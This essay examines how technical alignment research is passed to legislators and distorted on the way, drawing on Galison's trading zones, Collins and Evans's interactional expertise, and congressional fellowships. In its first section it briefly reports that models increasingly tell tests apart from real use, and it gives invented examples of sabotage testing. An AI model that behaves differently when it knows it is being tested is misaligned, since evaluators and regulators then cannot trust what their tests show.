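# How technical alignment research reaches AI policymakers and how it is distorted on the way

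## What travels from research to policy, and what counts as distortion

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Companies, universities, non-profit groups and a few government institutes do this research, and parts of it have ended up in law. The European Union's AI Act, given final approval in May 2024, requires developers of certain powerful models to evaluate them, and identifies those models partly by how much computation was used to train them. American legislators have put related ideas into bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

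The people who write and vote on these laws mostly learn about the research second- or third-hand, and a claim can change each time someone passes it on. Some changes are harmless, and a few are unavoidable in writing a workable law. Others lead to laws based on findings that no researcher made.

### What the research consists of

Alignment researchers produce test results, methods for testing and training models, warnings about failures that stronger models might show, and forecasts of when such models will arrive. The evidence behind these varies a great deal, but a forecast and a measurement look much alike in a one-page briefing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. According to the report, the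 evidence for others, especially those that depend on future capabilities, comes mainly from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Researchers give the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in a piece of software, decide which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets, and score the results. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with a search tool and ten tries, so a failure shows only that the testers did not get the model to do the task under those conditions. Success can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They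 add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings, including why it gave a particular answer. It is hard to achieve because nobody writes those workings by hand. A modern model is a network of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. A developer can therefore read every number in the model and still not know why it refused a request. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers typically look for a pattern of activity that seems to correspond to a concept, change that pattern, and see whether the behaviour changes too. This usually gives them a partial account of one behaviour in one model.

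Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single operations on real numbers as computers store them. A developer that runs 20,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, uses about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but it is only a rough proxy for capability. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements were coming increasingly from refinements after initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

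### From paper to legal text

"Policymakers" covers several groups with quite different jobs. Legislators vote on a text, and their staff decide much of what reaches them. Government agencies interpret and enforce the law. Standards bodies, which are committees of engineers, company representatives and officials, write technical details that a statute leaves open. Expert drafters are academics and other specialists whom a government appoints to write a text directly, as the European Commission did for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. All of these groups have a heavy workload. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counted 1,346 AI bills in 48 American states in 2026, with months of the year left.

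The usual route to policy starts with a paper that sets out a method, a result and a list of limitations. A summary follows, which may be the paper's own abstract, a company's announcement or a large review. The *International AI Safety Report* is a careful example of such a review, with more than 30 writers, outside reviewers and a panel of government nominees. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so others must decide what requirements, if any, its findings justify.

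That often happens in the briefing, when an adviser, a campaigner or a lobbyist reduces the summary to a page or a half-hour meeting. Scientists are seldom present. *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Kirshenbaum, 2025) draws on interviews with 30 senior congressional staffers, none of whom would call a scientist first with a question about science. They turned instead to party leaders, colleagues in other offices and industry lobbyists. The sample is small and covers only one legislature.

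At the drafting stage, legislative lawyers turn an aim into definitions and duties, and committees may publish reports explaining what they think the problem is. These reports are useful because they show a claim partway between research and law. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports from American state committees with academic work on human-computer interaction. The committees tended to list risks in isolation, while the academics stressed how a technology and its social setting produce risks together. Amendments and bargaining then turn the draft into legal text, and agencies and standards bodies continue to work out what it means for years afterwards.

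Many ideas skip steps on the way from research to policy. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks are a developer's own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices in them into legal duties. In such cases a company document may matter more than any paper. Information also needs to flow from policy back to research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on policymakers to make frontier developers report more, so that researchers have information to study.

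"Translation" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this process. Drawing on two case studies, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue in *Troubling translation* that the call to translate research into policy overlooks how policymaking works, and that getting research into policy depends heavily on lasting relationships. Research on trading zones, settings in which groups cooperate without agreeing on what their shared terms mean, offers one explanation for this.

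### Four ways a claim changes

Distortion is a change in a claim's content or certainty that the underlying research does not support. This includes understatement as well as hype. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases (2022)* applied automatic classifiers to 1.1 million pairs of findings and news reports. Journalists tended to play down the certainty of findings from a paper's abstract and to overstate findings from its limitations section.

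Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, matched 800 findings from papers with the same findings in science news or tweets, and asked people with a degree in the field to rate both versions. The causal claim changed in 54 per cent of pairs and the level of certainty in 60 per cent. The reported version was more general than the original in 49 per cent. Computer science had the largest share of findings reported with more certainty than in the paper, at 43.5 per cent. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed, and they should not be applied to statutes, which pass through many more hands than a news story. They show that a report can stay on topic and sound faithful while changing the claim.

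For alignment research, four kinds of change matter most. The sentences that illustrate them here are inventions.

The most common distortion is probably the lost condition, in which someone repeats a finding without the circumstances under which it held. Suppose a paper reports that, with ten attempts per task, a model broke into six of ten test computers that had no active defences, and someone writes in a briefing that "the model succeeds in 60 per cent of cyberattacks". The briefing omits the ten attempts and the lack of defences, which are central to the finding. Wührl and colleagues give a real case from psychology, where a result about fathers and adolescents became one about "parents" and "kids". Dropping hedges such as "up to" and "about" is the same kind of distortion, since they mark the limits of a result.

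A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something harder to measure, and distortion occurs when someone treats the proxy as the thing itself. Suppose a paper reports that "among the 40 models we tested, those with more training compute generally scored higher on virology questions," and someone restates this as "models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have no dangerous knowledge of virology." The restatement turns a tendency in test scores, which had exceptions, into a guarantee about danger. It also relies on a second proxy, because a score on virology questions only stands in for the ability to do harm.

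In the third kind of distortion, a word is kept but its meaning changes. Suppose a researcher writes, "The model is well aligned, following its developer's instructions in 97 per cent of trials," and a committee report then says, "Tests show that the model is well aligned with the interests of the public." Both uses of "aligned" are legitimate. The *International AI Safety Report* notes in its glossary that the word can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. But the test measured only whether the model followed its developer's instructions.

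Shifts like this can survive for decades. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced the claim that irrigation accounts for 70 per cent of the world's freshwater withdrawals, as part of a study of more than 3,600 documents. Some authors had changed "withdrawals" to "consumption". Much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers and so is not consumed, which means that 70 per cent of withdrawals supports quite different policies from 70 per cent of consumption.

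Finally, someone may misstate a claim on purpose. For example, a lobbyist might read "We saw no sabotage in 200 trials, but our tests could not rule it out" and write "Independent testing has ruled out sabotage." A tired assistant could write the same words by accident. The difference is that the lobbyist knows the claim is wrong, which the text alone does not reveal.

### Simplification and honest disagreement

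Judges and inspectors need a clear threshold they can apply. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) gives the example of speed limits, where most drivers prefer a posted number to a ban on driving at an "unreasonable rate of speed". A fixed limit penalizes some careful drivers and misses some reckless ones. Legislators accept those errors in exchange for certainty, and nobody reads a limit of 50 as a scientific finding that 51 is dangerous.

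Lawyers call a posted speed limit a rule and a ban on unreasonable speed a standard. According to the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), rules take more work to write because drafters must settle the content in advance, while standards take more work to apply because advisers and courts must settle it later. When a technology changes fast, a rule's clarity can become a burden because rewriting the rule is slow. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) weighs the same choice for frontier AI. It argues that rules give developers more certainty and make compliance easier to check, but also tempt companies to tick boxes and look for loopholes.

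*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an ambiguous phrase can also help a bill pass, because each side can vote for its own reading. The American void-for-vagueness doctrine limits this by requiring rules clear enough to guide behaviour. Still, a word with two meanings in a statute may be a compromise that everyone understood, in which case nobody has distorted anything. Someone does distort the research if they later cite it for a reading it doesn't support.

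"Developers shall test every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP" is a simplification because it gives an order, while "every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is dangerous" is a distortion because it misdescribes the world. The distinction is not strict, since orders also presuppose facts. A duty to run a test, for example, presupposes that a usable test exists. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) examined policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found several duties that required tools researchers did not yet have. Governments required evaluations, for instance, while researchers lacked a comprehensive and reliable way to perform them. Such a presupposition is a claim about the state of the research, and readers can check it like any other claim.

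A legislator who sides with the more worried or the less worried researchers in an honest disagreement is not distorting the research. The *International AI Safety Report* has contributors who differ on how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists priorities that its contributors agree on, though they do not agree on how to rank them. It is distortion to present either camp's view as what researchers agree on, or to describe a settled finding as an open dispute. Some disputes that seem to be about evidence are about values. For example, experiments cannot settle whether a parliament should act early and risk a useless law or wait and risk the harm.

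### The test

The test for distortion is to compare the claim in the policy text with the claim in the source on four points: the conditions, the quantity that researchers measured, the meaning of the key words, and the degree of certainty. If any of these has changed, the next step is to check whether other research available at the time supports the new version, because a legislator may have relied on a better study than the one usually cited.

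The source of a policy claim is often hard to find. Puy and colleagues observed that policy documents rarely cited a source for the irrigation figures, and statutes seldom have footnotes. One then has to look for the link in committee reports, testimony or a law's preamble, and sometimes it remains a guess. Where intermediate documents survive, they can also show at which step the claim changed, and that step may be the researchers' own abstract.

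The comparison shows that a claim changed, but not why. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) found in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* that congressional staff use science more often to support positions their office has already taken than to form new ones. That habit favours convenient quotations, which can still be accurate. Calling a misstatement deliberate requires evidence of what the speaker knew, such as an internal message or a correction the speaker received and ignored.

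## Trading zones and interactional expertise: how groups cooperate without a shared language

Even honest and competent people can distort a claim on its way into law, because researchers and legislators seldom learn how the other group thinks. Historians and sociologists of science have studied such gaps since the late 1980s, mostly among scientists. They began by asking why groups that barely understand one another often work together very well.

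### Agreeing on the exchange

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that nobody can fully translate one scientific theory into its rival. Followers of Newton and Einstein, for example, mean different things by "mass". In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison saw a similar gap between physicists working at the same time. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders each had their own journals, conferences and standards of proof, yet they constantly relied on each other's results.

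Galison borrowed an explanation from anthropologists who study trade. Two groups can agree on the rules of an exchange without agreeing on what the goods mean. In Colombia's Cauca Valley, for instance, some peasants secretly held a banknote during a child's baptism, believing that the blessing would pass to the note and that the note would later return to its owner, bringing other notes with it. A landowner who sold a peasant eggs for that note in his shop saw it as ordinary money, but they could still trade. Galison calls the setting for such local coordination a trading zone. It may be a room, a set of shared symbols, or both.

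His main scientific example is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists and engineers developed radar from late 1940. Their radar used microwaves, whose wavelengths are about the size of ordinary electrical components, so the engineers' usual circuit calculations failed. The theorist Julian Schwinger could work out how microwaves behave from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but engineers could hardly design a radar set that way. So Schwinger's group learned to describe an awkward piece of hollow pipe by an "equivalent circuit", an imaginary arrangement of ordinary components that gave the same output for the same input, which engineers could use in their normal algebra. This left out the details of the fields inside the pipe, but that did no harm because the theorists knew which quantities the engineers would measure.

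Galison compares such inventions to contact languages. A pidgin is a simplified language that groups create for a limited purpose such as trade, and nobody speaks it as a mother tongue. It becomes a creole when it is rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. In his account, biochemistry began as a makeshift between biology and chemistry and became a field in which students now train from the start. Many pidgins never become creoles. "Neutronics", a field that some nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to found after 1945, more or less vanished.

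When a group simplifies its work, the omissions matter a good deal for policy. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote two textbooks on quantum field theory, the first for experimenters and the second for theorists. The first gave rules for drawing diagrams, turning each line into an expression and adding up the results, while the second gave the proofs. Galison lists what Bjorken and Drell left out of the experimenters' version, including exceptional cases, much of the mathematical structure and the links to a deeper explanation. He doesn't consider that version inferior, and some of its calculations were harder than the proofs in the other volume. But a reader with only the rules would struggle to tell where they stop working.

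A trading zone can be as small as a single number, as in a case Galison describes in *Trading with the Enemy*. Around 1990, a group of string theorists and a group of mathematicians had both calculated how many curves of a certain type fit on a certain surface. Neither group could understand the other's methods, but both could see that their answers, 317,206,375 and 2,682,549,425, differed. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program and arrived at the physicists' figure, and the two groups went on to write papers together and train students. The number worked as a trading zone because each group could calculate it in its own way. If only the physicists had been able to calculate it, the mathematicians could have accepted or rejected the figure but not checked it.

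### Voluntary or coerced, merging or separate

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and their colleague Michael Gorman thought that Galison had described only one kind of trading zone. In 2007 they proposed a two-by-two table that sorts trading zones by how far one party coerces the other and by whether the groups end up merging. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) restates and extends the table. The three use "trading zone" only where the parties have trouble translating, and consider other exchanges just trade.

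| | The groups merge | The groups stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly voluntary** | Biologists and chemists create biochemistry | Gravitational-wave physicists and astronomers plan joint observations |
| **Mostly coerced** | A conquering state replaces a people's language with its own | Galley slaves pull on poles, perhaps without knowing that they are moving a ship |

The conquest example comes from older histories of empire. Galison doubts that a pure case ever existed, because even slaveholders' cultures changed greatly through the influence of the people they enslaved. Most contact between AI researchers and legislators belongs at the top right. The two professions cooperate by sharing a small part of what they do, and nobody expects them to merge. Once a law is in force, though, the relationship is closer to the galley example, because developers have to supply what the law demands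 whether or not they see the point.

In the 2017 paper, Collins and colleagues added four forms of contact between groups that stay separate. One is the ambassador, who leaves the home group long enough to learn how another group thinks, then represents that thinking at home. Gravitational-wave physicists, for example, had to decide how many possible detections to report to astronomers, who would then point telescopes at the source. In December 2016, a physicist advised colleagues by email that the astronomers would prefer too many alerts to too few.

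A referred expert, by contrast, moves to a new group and brings expertise learned in the old one. For example, some astrophysicists joined the gravitational-wave teams. They learned to talk gravitational-wave physics, and their new colleagues could ask them what astrophysicists would think of a plan.

Groups can also buy what they need as a specified deliverable, in which case only the buyer has to understand what it is for. A contractor can install a seismometer of a given sensitivity at a given spot without knowing that physicists will use its readings to throw out data spoiled by ground tremors. This works badly when the buyer can't specify exactly what is needed in advance, as the Cardiff sociologists found when they hired a software firm to build a program for their experiments. They had expected the firm to adjust as it learned more about the research, but it delivered what the specification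 said and charged extra for anything else, and they eventually hired their own programmer.

A multidisciplinary project, in the 2017 paper's sense, is a collection of such deliverables. Each specialist contributes a part, and someone has to fit the parts together. Collins and colleagues think this person would need to be fluent in every discipline involved. Funders usually assume that the parts will fit together by themselves, and Collins and colleagues are openly pessimistic about the results.

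### Talking physics without doing physics

Ambassadors and managers need what Collins called interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language gained by long contact with its practitioners. Collins began fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and after some years he noticed that he was having technical conversations with them although he could not do their work. Doing the work itself takes contributory expertise, which Collins and Evans define as enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully in an activity, according to a review of their book in American Scientist (2008). They had introduced the distinction in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* as part of a theory of who should take part in technical decisions. They wanted to keep that question separate from who has a political right to take part.

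"Language" here means much more than vocabulary. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument from 2000 that shows what else it includes. Barry Barish, who directed the American gravitational-wave project LIGO, was about to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. A disaffected LIGO scientist thought the team still did not understand the sources of noise well enough. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise almost to the level required, and that the extra length would close the remaining gap.

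Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled" at the time. It had not been, though the large detectors would need this arrangement to get more light into the instrument. When Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the arrangement, Barish said, "Of course," but he expected only tedious technical problems, not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had found that the noise figure held only for the prototype as the team had run it, and the full-size machines would run differently. Barish's reasoning was clear enough for anyone to follow and accept, but asking about power recycling required knowing that it existed and that a change of configuration might matter. In notes written for publication, Collins stopped the transcript just before his question and invited readers to guess it, warning that a clear explanation makes people feel they understand more than they do. A good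 policy briefing presumably has the same effect on policymakers.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans tested interactional expertise with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender, sees only their answers, and tries to tell which is which. The first experiments involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. In a later one, Collins, who had spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, answered questions about their field as if he were one of them, and he passed when a panel of judges compared his answers with a physicist's.

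Collins and Evans acknowledge that the conditions were generous. The organisers banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked about personal history, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate. The experimenters edited the dialogues to remove telltale differences of style and had the judges concentrate on the substance. So the game showed that one man with exceptional exposure could talk like a physicist within those limits. It did not show that he could do physics. When he later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, he ended up in a heated dispute with the physicists, and he now calls the attempt futile. The game also did not test whether he would spot a weakness in an unfamiliar result. The exchange with Barish is better evidence on that point, though it is a single conversation that Collins himself selected.

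Collins and Evans also hold a much bolder view, the strong interactional hypothesis, that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become so fluent in their language that no purely verbal test could tell them apart. They looked for its limit by studying people who had been blind from a very early age, and were surprised not to find one. Even so, they call it a conjecture that is hard to prove or disprove, and they now think it needs modifying for some conditions present from birth that affect early brain development. Applying their work to AI policy requires only the weaker claim that long conversation teaches people things that reading doesn't.

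### Objections to the concept

Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, complained that the category of interactional expertise groups activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators together, although they know very different things. They also thought that Collins had misunderstood how far knowledge depends on having a body. Collins argued in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), published in the same journal issue, that a community's language does depend on its members' bodies, but that a single member can learn the language without having such a body. His usual example was the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Madeleine, a woman who was almost completely disabled from birth and yet spoke fluently. Collins and Evans have since conceded that her case is weak evidence, because Sacks was writing for another purpose.

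The complaint about levelling has more force in policy, where "she really understands the technical side" can mean almost anything. Collins and Evans admit that interactional expertise comes in degrees and suggest some ways to gauge it. One is to ask how long a person has spent talking with the core specialists. Another is to see whether the person already knows which publications those specialists ignore. In 1996, for example, the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed early detections of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. It looked like any other paper to an outsider, but the gravitational-wave community ignored it. A staffer searching for studies of AI deception is in the outsider's position and may well pick a paper that researchers in the field have stopped citing.

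Other critics find the concept too demanding. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) wanted it to cover anyone who can interact "interestingly and productively" with specialists, so that more kinds of people could contribute to research and technical decisions. Goddiksen (2014) accepted that people might acquire it through ordinary teaching. Collins and Evans replied that the science taught in classrooms is quite different from research at the frontier. They also feared that a loose definition would include parents who were convinced that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their child's autism. Those parents had a lot at stake and had read widely, but could not tell which papers the specialists took seriously.

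This reply is persuasive about vaccines, but if the standard is ten years of immersion, almost nobody in a legislature will ever meet it. It would be more useful to know how much a few months can achieve, but Collins and Evans offer no measurements of that. Interactional expertise also may not be what gets outsiders a hearing. Collins and Evans often cite the American AIDS activists who learned enough medicine to influence how researchers ran drug trials, but Steven Epstein, the sociologist who studied those activists, thinks this learning mattered less to their success than Collins and Evans suggest.

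### Boundary objects, genuine and counterfeit

Groups can also cooperate through shared objects, without anyone learning a language. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied the early years of a zoology museum at Berkeley, where amateur collectors and professional scientists used the same specimens, field notes and maps for different ends. They called these boundary objects, meaning things flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. Galison sees a boundary object as a trading language at a single moment, described by its vocabulary with little attention to its grammar. Collins and colleagues warn that people often use the term loosely, as if naming a boundary object explained how the cooperation works.

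Laws contain many possible boundary objects, such as "evaluation", "transparency" and "frontier model", which let people with different aims work on one text. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that some shared terms in AI governance only look like boundary objects. In the paper's account, groups using a genuine boundary object know that they read the term differently, whereas groups using a "counterfeit boundary object" each believe that the other reads it the same way, when the two readings are incompatible. The paper's examples are psychological words in AI rules, but the definition would fit other terms too.

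The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure what anyone believed. This is a limitation because calling a term counterfeit requires knowing what each party thought the other meant. That is rarely clear from a statute, though it might be from drafting notes or interviews. The paper also describes interactional expertise as "vocabulary fluency without inside knowledge". Collins and Evans would reject this description because they hold that a practitioner's language carries much of the inside knowledge.

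A hidden difference in meaning can cause trouble when later actions depend on the meaning. The Colombian peasant and landowner could misunderstand each other about the banknote indefinitely because nothing they did afterwards depended on what it meant. With a statute, a company eventually has to comply with the wording and an inspector has to decide whether it has. If legislators took "evaluation" to mean proof of safety and researchers took it to mean a test under stated conditions, they could quickly agree on a clause and discover the difference only years later, during an enforcement case.

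### What should happen in AI policy

Neither Galison nor Collins wrote about AI legislation, but their work implies some fairly definite predictions about it.

This theory implies that policymakers who only read about a finding are likely to miss the conditions under which it holds. An experimental physicist at the Radiation Laboratory complained that seminars seldom went into enough detail and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". His remedy was to have people work in the same group. An aide who reads that a model failed to complete a cyberattack has no particular reason to ask what tools the testers gave it, but a researcher present at the drafting will probably ask unprompted. Clauses that researchers and drafters worked out together over months should therefore keep such conditions more often than clauses based on a brief or a single hearing. If the two kinds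 of clause turn out equally accurate, this part of the theory is wrong, or at least unimportant for law.

The losses should also follow a pattern, with numbers and procedures arriving more or less intact, like the calculation rules in Bjorken and Drell's first volume, and exceptions and reasons going missing. For example, a law would state a compute threshold correctly but leave out when compute is a poor guide to capability. Texts that got the figures wrong but kept the caveats would be evidence against this prediction.

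Recent contact with researchers probably matters more than credentials for people who carry research into government. Collins and Evans suspect that interactional expertise fades or becomes distorted without regular conversation with practitioners, though they say the idea still needs testing. Contributory expertise also goes out of date. They cite Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, eminent scientists whose outdated views on AIDS contributed to the South African government's decision to withhold antiretroviral drugs from pregnant women. AI moves so fast that both kinds of expertise presumably go out of date within a year or two. Policy fellows, who resemble ambassadors, and researchers whom a government recruits, who resemble referred experts, will therefore probably preserve the conditions on a finding well at first and less well the longer they stay away from research.

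Collins and colleagues advise buyers to absorb expertise rather than purchase it when they cannot completely specify it at the outset. A government can specify a count of training FLOP in advance and buy it from a contractor that knows nothing about the law. It cannot easily specify a search for dangerous capabilities, because good testers change their plans according to what they find. An agency without its own testers would probably receive exactly the test it ordered and have trouble judging what the result meant. Large expert reports with a separate author for each chapter face a related risk, that nobody understands all the chapters. Their mistakes probably cluster where one specialist relies on another's conclusion.

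A counterfeit term should attract few amendments during drafting and then cause disputes once somebody has to apply it, because the people negotiating don't know that they disagree about its meaning. If they knew, they would argue about the definition or leave it vague on purpose. An early argument about a definition may therefore be a fairly good sign.

### When the parties are opponents

Nearly all the evidence behind these ideas comes from people who shared a goal. The physicists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory were trying to win a war, and the gravitational-wave physicists and the astronomers both hoped to detect a signal. A company that expects a bill to be expensive and a campaign group that wants it passed have no such common goal, and either might be glad to see a caveat disappear. More contact would not fix this and could make it worse, because a lobbyist with excellent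 interactional expertise knows which caveat to drop and how to make the omission sound natural.

Galison argues that trade does not require equality. The radar engineers had far less prestige than the physicists, but they still changed how Schwinger did fundamental theory after the war. Galison argues that trade does not require shared values either, and cites Boyd Fuller's study of disputes over water in the Florida Everglades. Regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests "exploded" in some of their early meetings, but they eventually settled the terms for negotiating a limited set of recommendations on water management without any group giving up its principles. Galison leaves open why some such attempts succeed while others fail. One likely obstacle in legislation is that a party may be content with no deal, since the existing law then stays in place.

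The theory therefore explains distortion best when the people involved wanted to get the claim right. Akerlof and colleagues found that congressional staff use science more often to support a position than to form one, which suggests that this is often not the case. Errors from ignorance should fall on both sides of a dispute and become rarer as the groups have more contact, while errors from interest should favour whoever introduced them and persist after correction. Many cases will show both patterns, because people also make honest mistakes in their own favour.

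## People who carry research into government

If policymakers need long conversations to understand the conditions under which a finding holds, someone has to be available for those conversations. Few researchers take ordinary government jobs. Reuel and colleagues cite American figures from 2017 showing that less than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government, while more than 65 per cent went to companies. Most contact between researchers and policymakers therefore depends on special arrangements, each with its own funder and weaknesses.

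### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

A policy fellowship puts a specialist in a government office for a year or two, usually at a charity's expense. TechCongress, a non-profit, has run such fellowships in the US Congress since 2015 and has placed nearly 140 technologists, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. It placed 14 in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026, but 16 arrived that January. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows, of whom eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee.

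Nine of the 15 fellows have AI in their portfolios, mostly alongside other subjects. One covers AI together with electricity transmission and data centre permits, another AI and the future of work. None of the entries mentions alignment research or the testing of models. The fellows' backgrounds are just as varied. TechCongress' *january 2026 congressional innovation fellows* lists a cryptography architect from LinkedIn and an engineer who has worked on machine learning and medical scans. Such people have contributory expertise in fields close to alignment research, but they would still have to learn its language.

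The TechCongress programme mainly teaches its fellows how Congress works, which is sensible training for people who already know computing. According to TechCongress, the three-week orientation in January 2026 covered how bills become law, how memos shape policy and how to navigate the committees. Fellows then write memos, do research and staff hearings, and report directly to a senior member of the office's staff.

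The Horizon Institute for Public Service is newer and concentrates on AI and biotechnology. Between 2022 and early 2026 it placed more than 80 fellows in Congress, the White House, federal agencies and think tanks, and it was training and placing 35 more in 2026, its largest group so far. Horizon funds each fellow for one or two years, according to a Rutgers University careers notice. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists the pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows. Among smaller schemes, fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertises one-year posts in federal offices for people with experience in AI, cybersecurity or policy.

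Short terms are a weakness because an office can lose its adviser just as the adviser becomes useful. But according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of 130 fellows went on to full-time jobs as congressional staff. One of them, Connor Sandagata, became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, with a portfolio that includes AI, export controls and data centre permits. Staying on preserves relationships inside Congress, but the adviser probably becomes less familiar with current research. These figures only measure employment, so they don't show whether a bill describes research more accurately when a fellow helped to write it.

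### The funders

A critic of Horizon can object that the same donors pay for AI safety research and for the staff who tell legislators what it means. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, provided $2.9 million to start Horizon, and Good Ventures added $11.8 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both funders have also supported a good deal of AI safety research. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, raises the same worry about independence, but about organisations that publish warnings about AI rather than congressional offices.

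The best defence of the fellowships is that a TechCongress fellow answers to a senior staffer, who answers to an elected member, and either can ignore the fellow's advice. TechCongress also promises equal numbers of fellows to the two parties. An office without a fellow doesn't get neutral advice either, since lobbyists were among the first people Kirshenbaum's staffers consulted.

This is a good answer to the accusation that donors give orders, but a weaker one to the accusation that they select for certain views, since a funder who picks people already worried about a particular risk doesn't need to instruct them. Selection would affect which subjects a fellow raises, though every memo could still be accurate. An office that knows who pays its adviser can at least take this into account.

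### Researchers on the government payroll

Governments have also hired researchers directly. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. In 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, including lawyers and economists. Taxpayers fund all three, and the staff ultimately answer to politicians.

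These researchers come closest to the arrangement that worked at the Radiation Laboratory, where the people doing the technical work sat near the people who needed the result. Reuel and colleagues report that the British government initially assigned its institute to test advanced models, do basic safety research and exchange information with others. A tester who works there knows what tools the model had and how many attempts it got, and can tell an official in person. Unlike the two institutes, the AI Office also enforces the law, so its staff have to judge whether a developer's tests satisfy a legal duty.

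Reuel and colleagues use the Boeing 737 to show what can happen when a regulator lacks this knowledge. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, a flight-control program. It was classified as low-risk, escaped closer scrutiny and later played a part in fatal crashes. Limited resources and industry pressure contributed too, so a few more software experts might not have been enough.

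Government researchers do not choose their ministers' priorities. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris AI Action Summit of early 2025, where the American vice-president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The British and American institutes both dropped "Safety" from their names that year. A team can keep running much the same tests under a new name, but its findings on loss of control may go unread. Another difficulty is that companies pay far more than governments do.

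### What Reuel and colleagues found in 2024, and what has changed

The review by Reuel and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows what these researchers were supposed to supply. It covered the EU AI Act, two Biden administration documents and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media. It found gaps well beyond the missing evaluations.

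The AI Act required training data to have "appropriate statistical properties" and required attention to bias, but researchers had no agreed definition of fairness to measure bias against. The EU and the United States both required developers of very large models to notify the government, but outsiders had no way to verify whether someone was training one. President Biden's executive order called for ways to detect synthetic content, which was hard to do unless the maker had marked it. China told providers of recommendation algorithms to stop the spread of "negative information". Techniques for training models to follow chosen values worked imperfectly, and users could get round them.

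A legislator may reasonably demand a tool that does not exist, hoping that someone will build it, but the demand becomes a problem when nobody involved knows that the tool doesn't exist.

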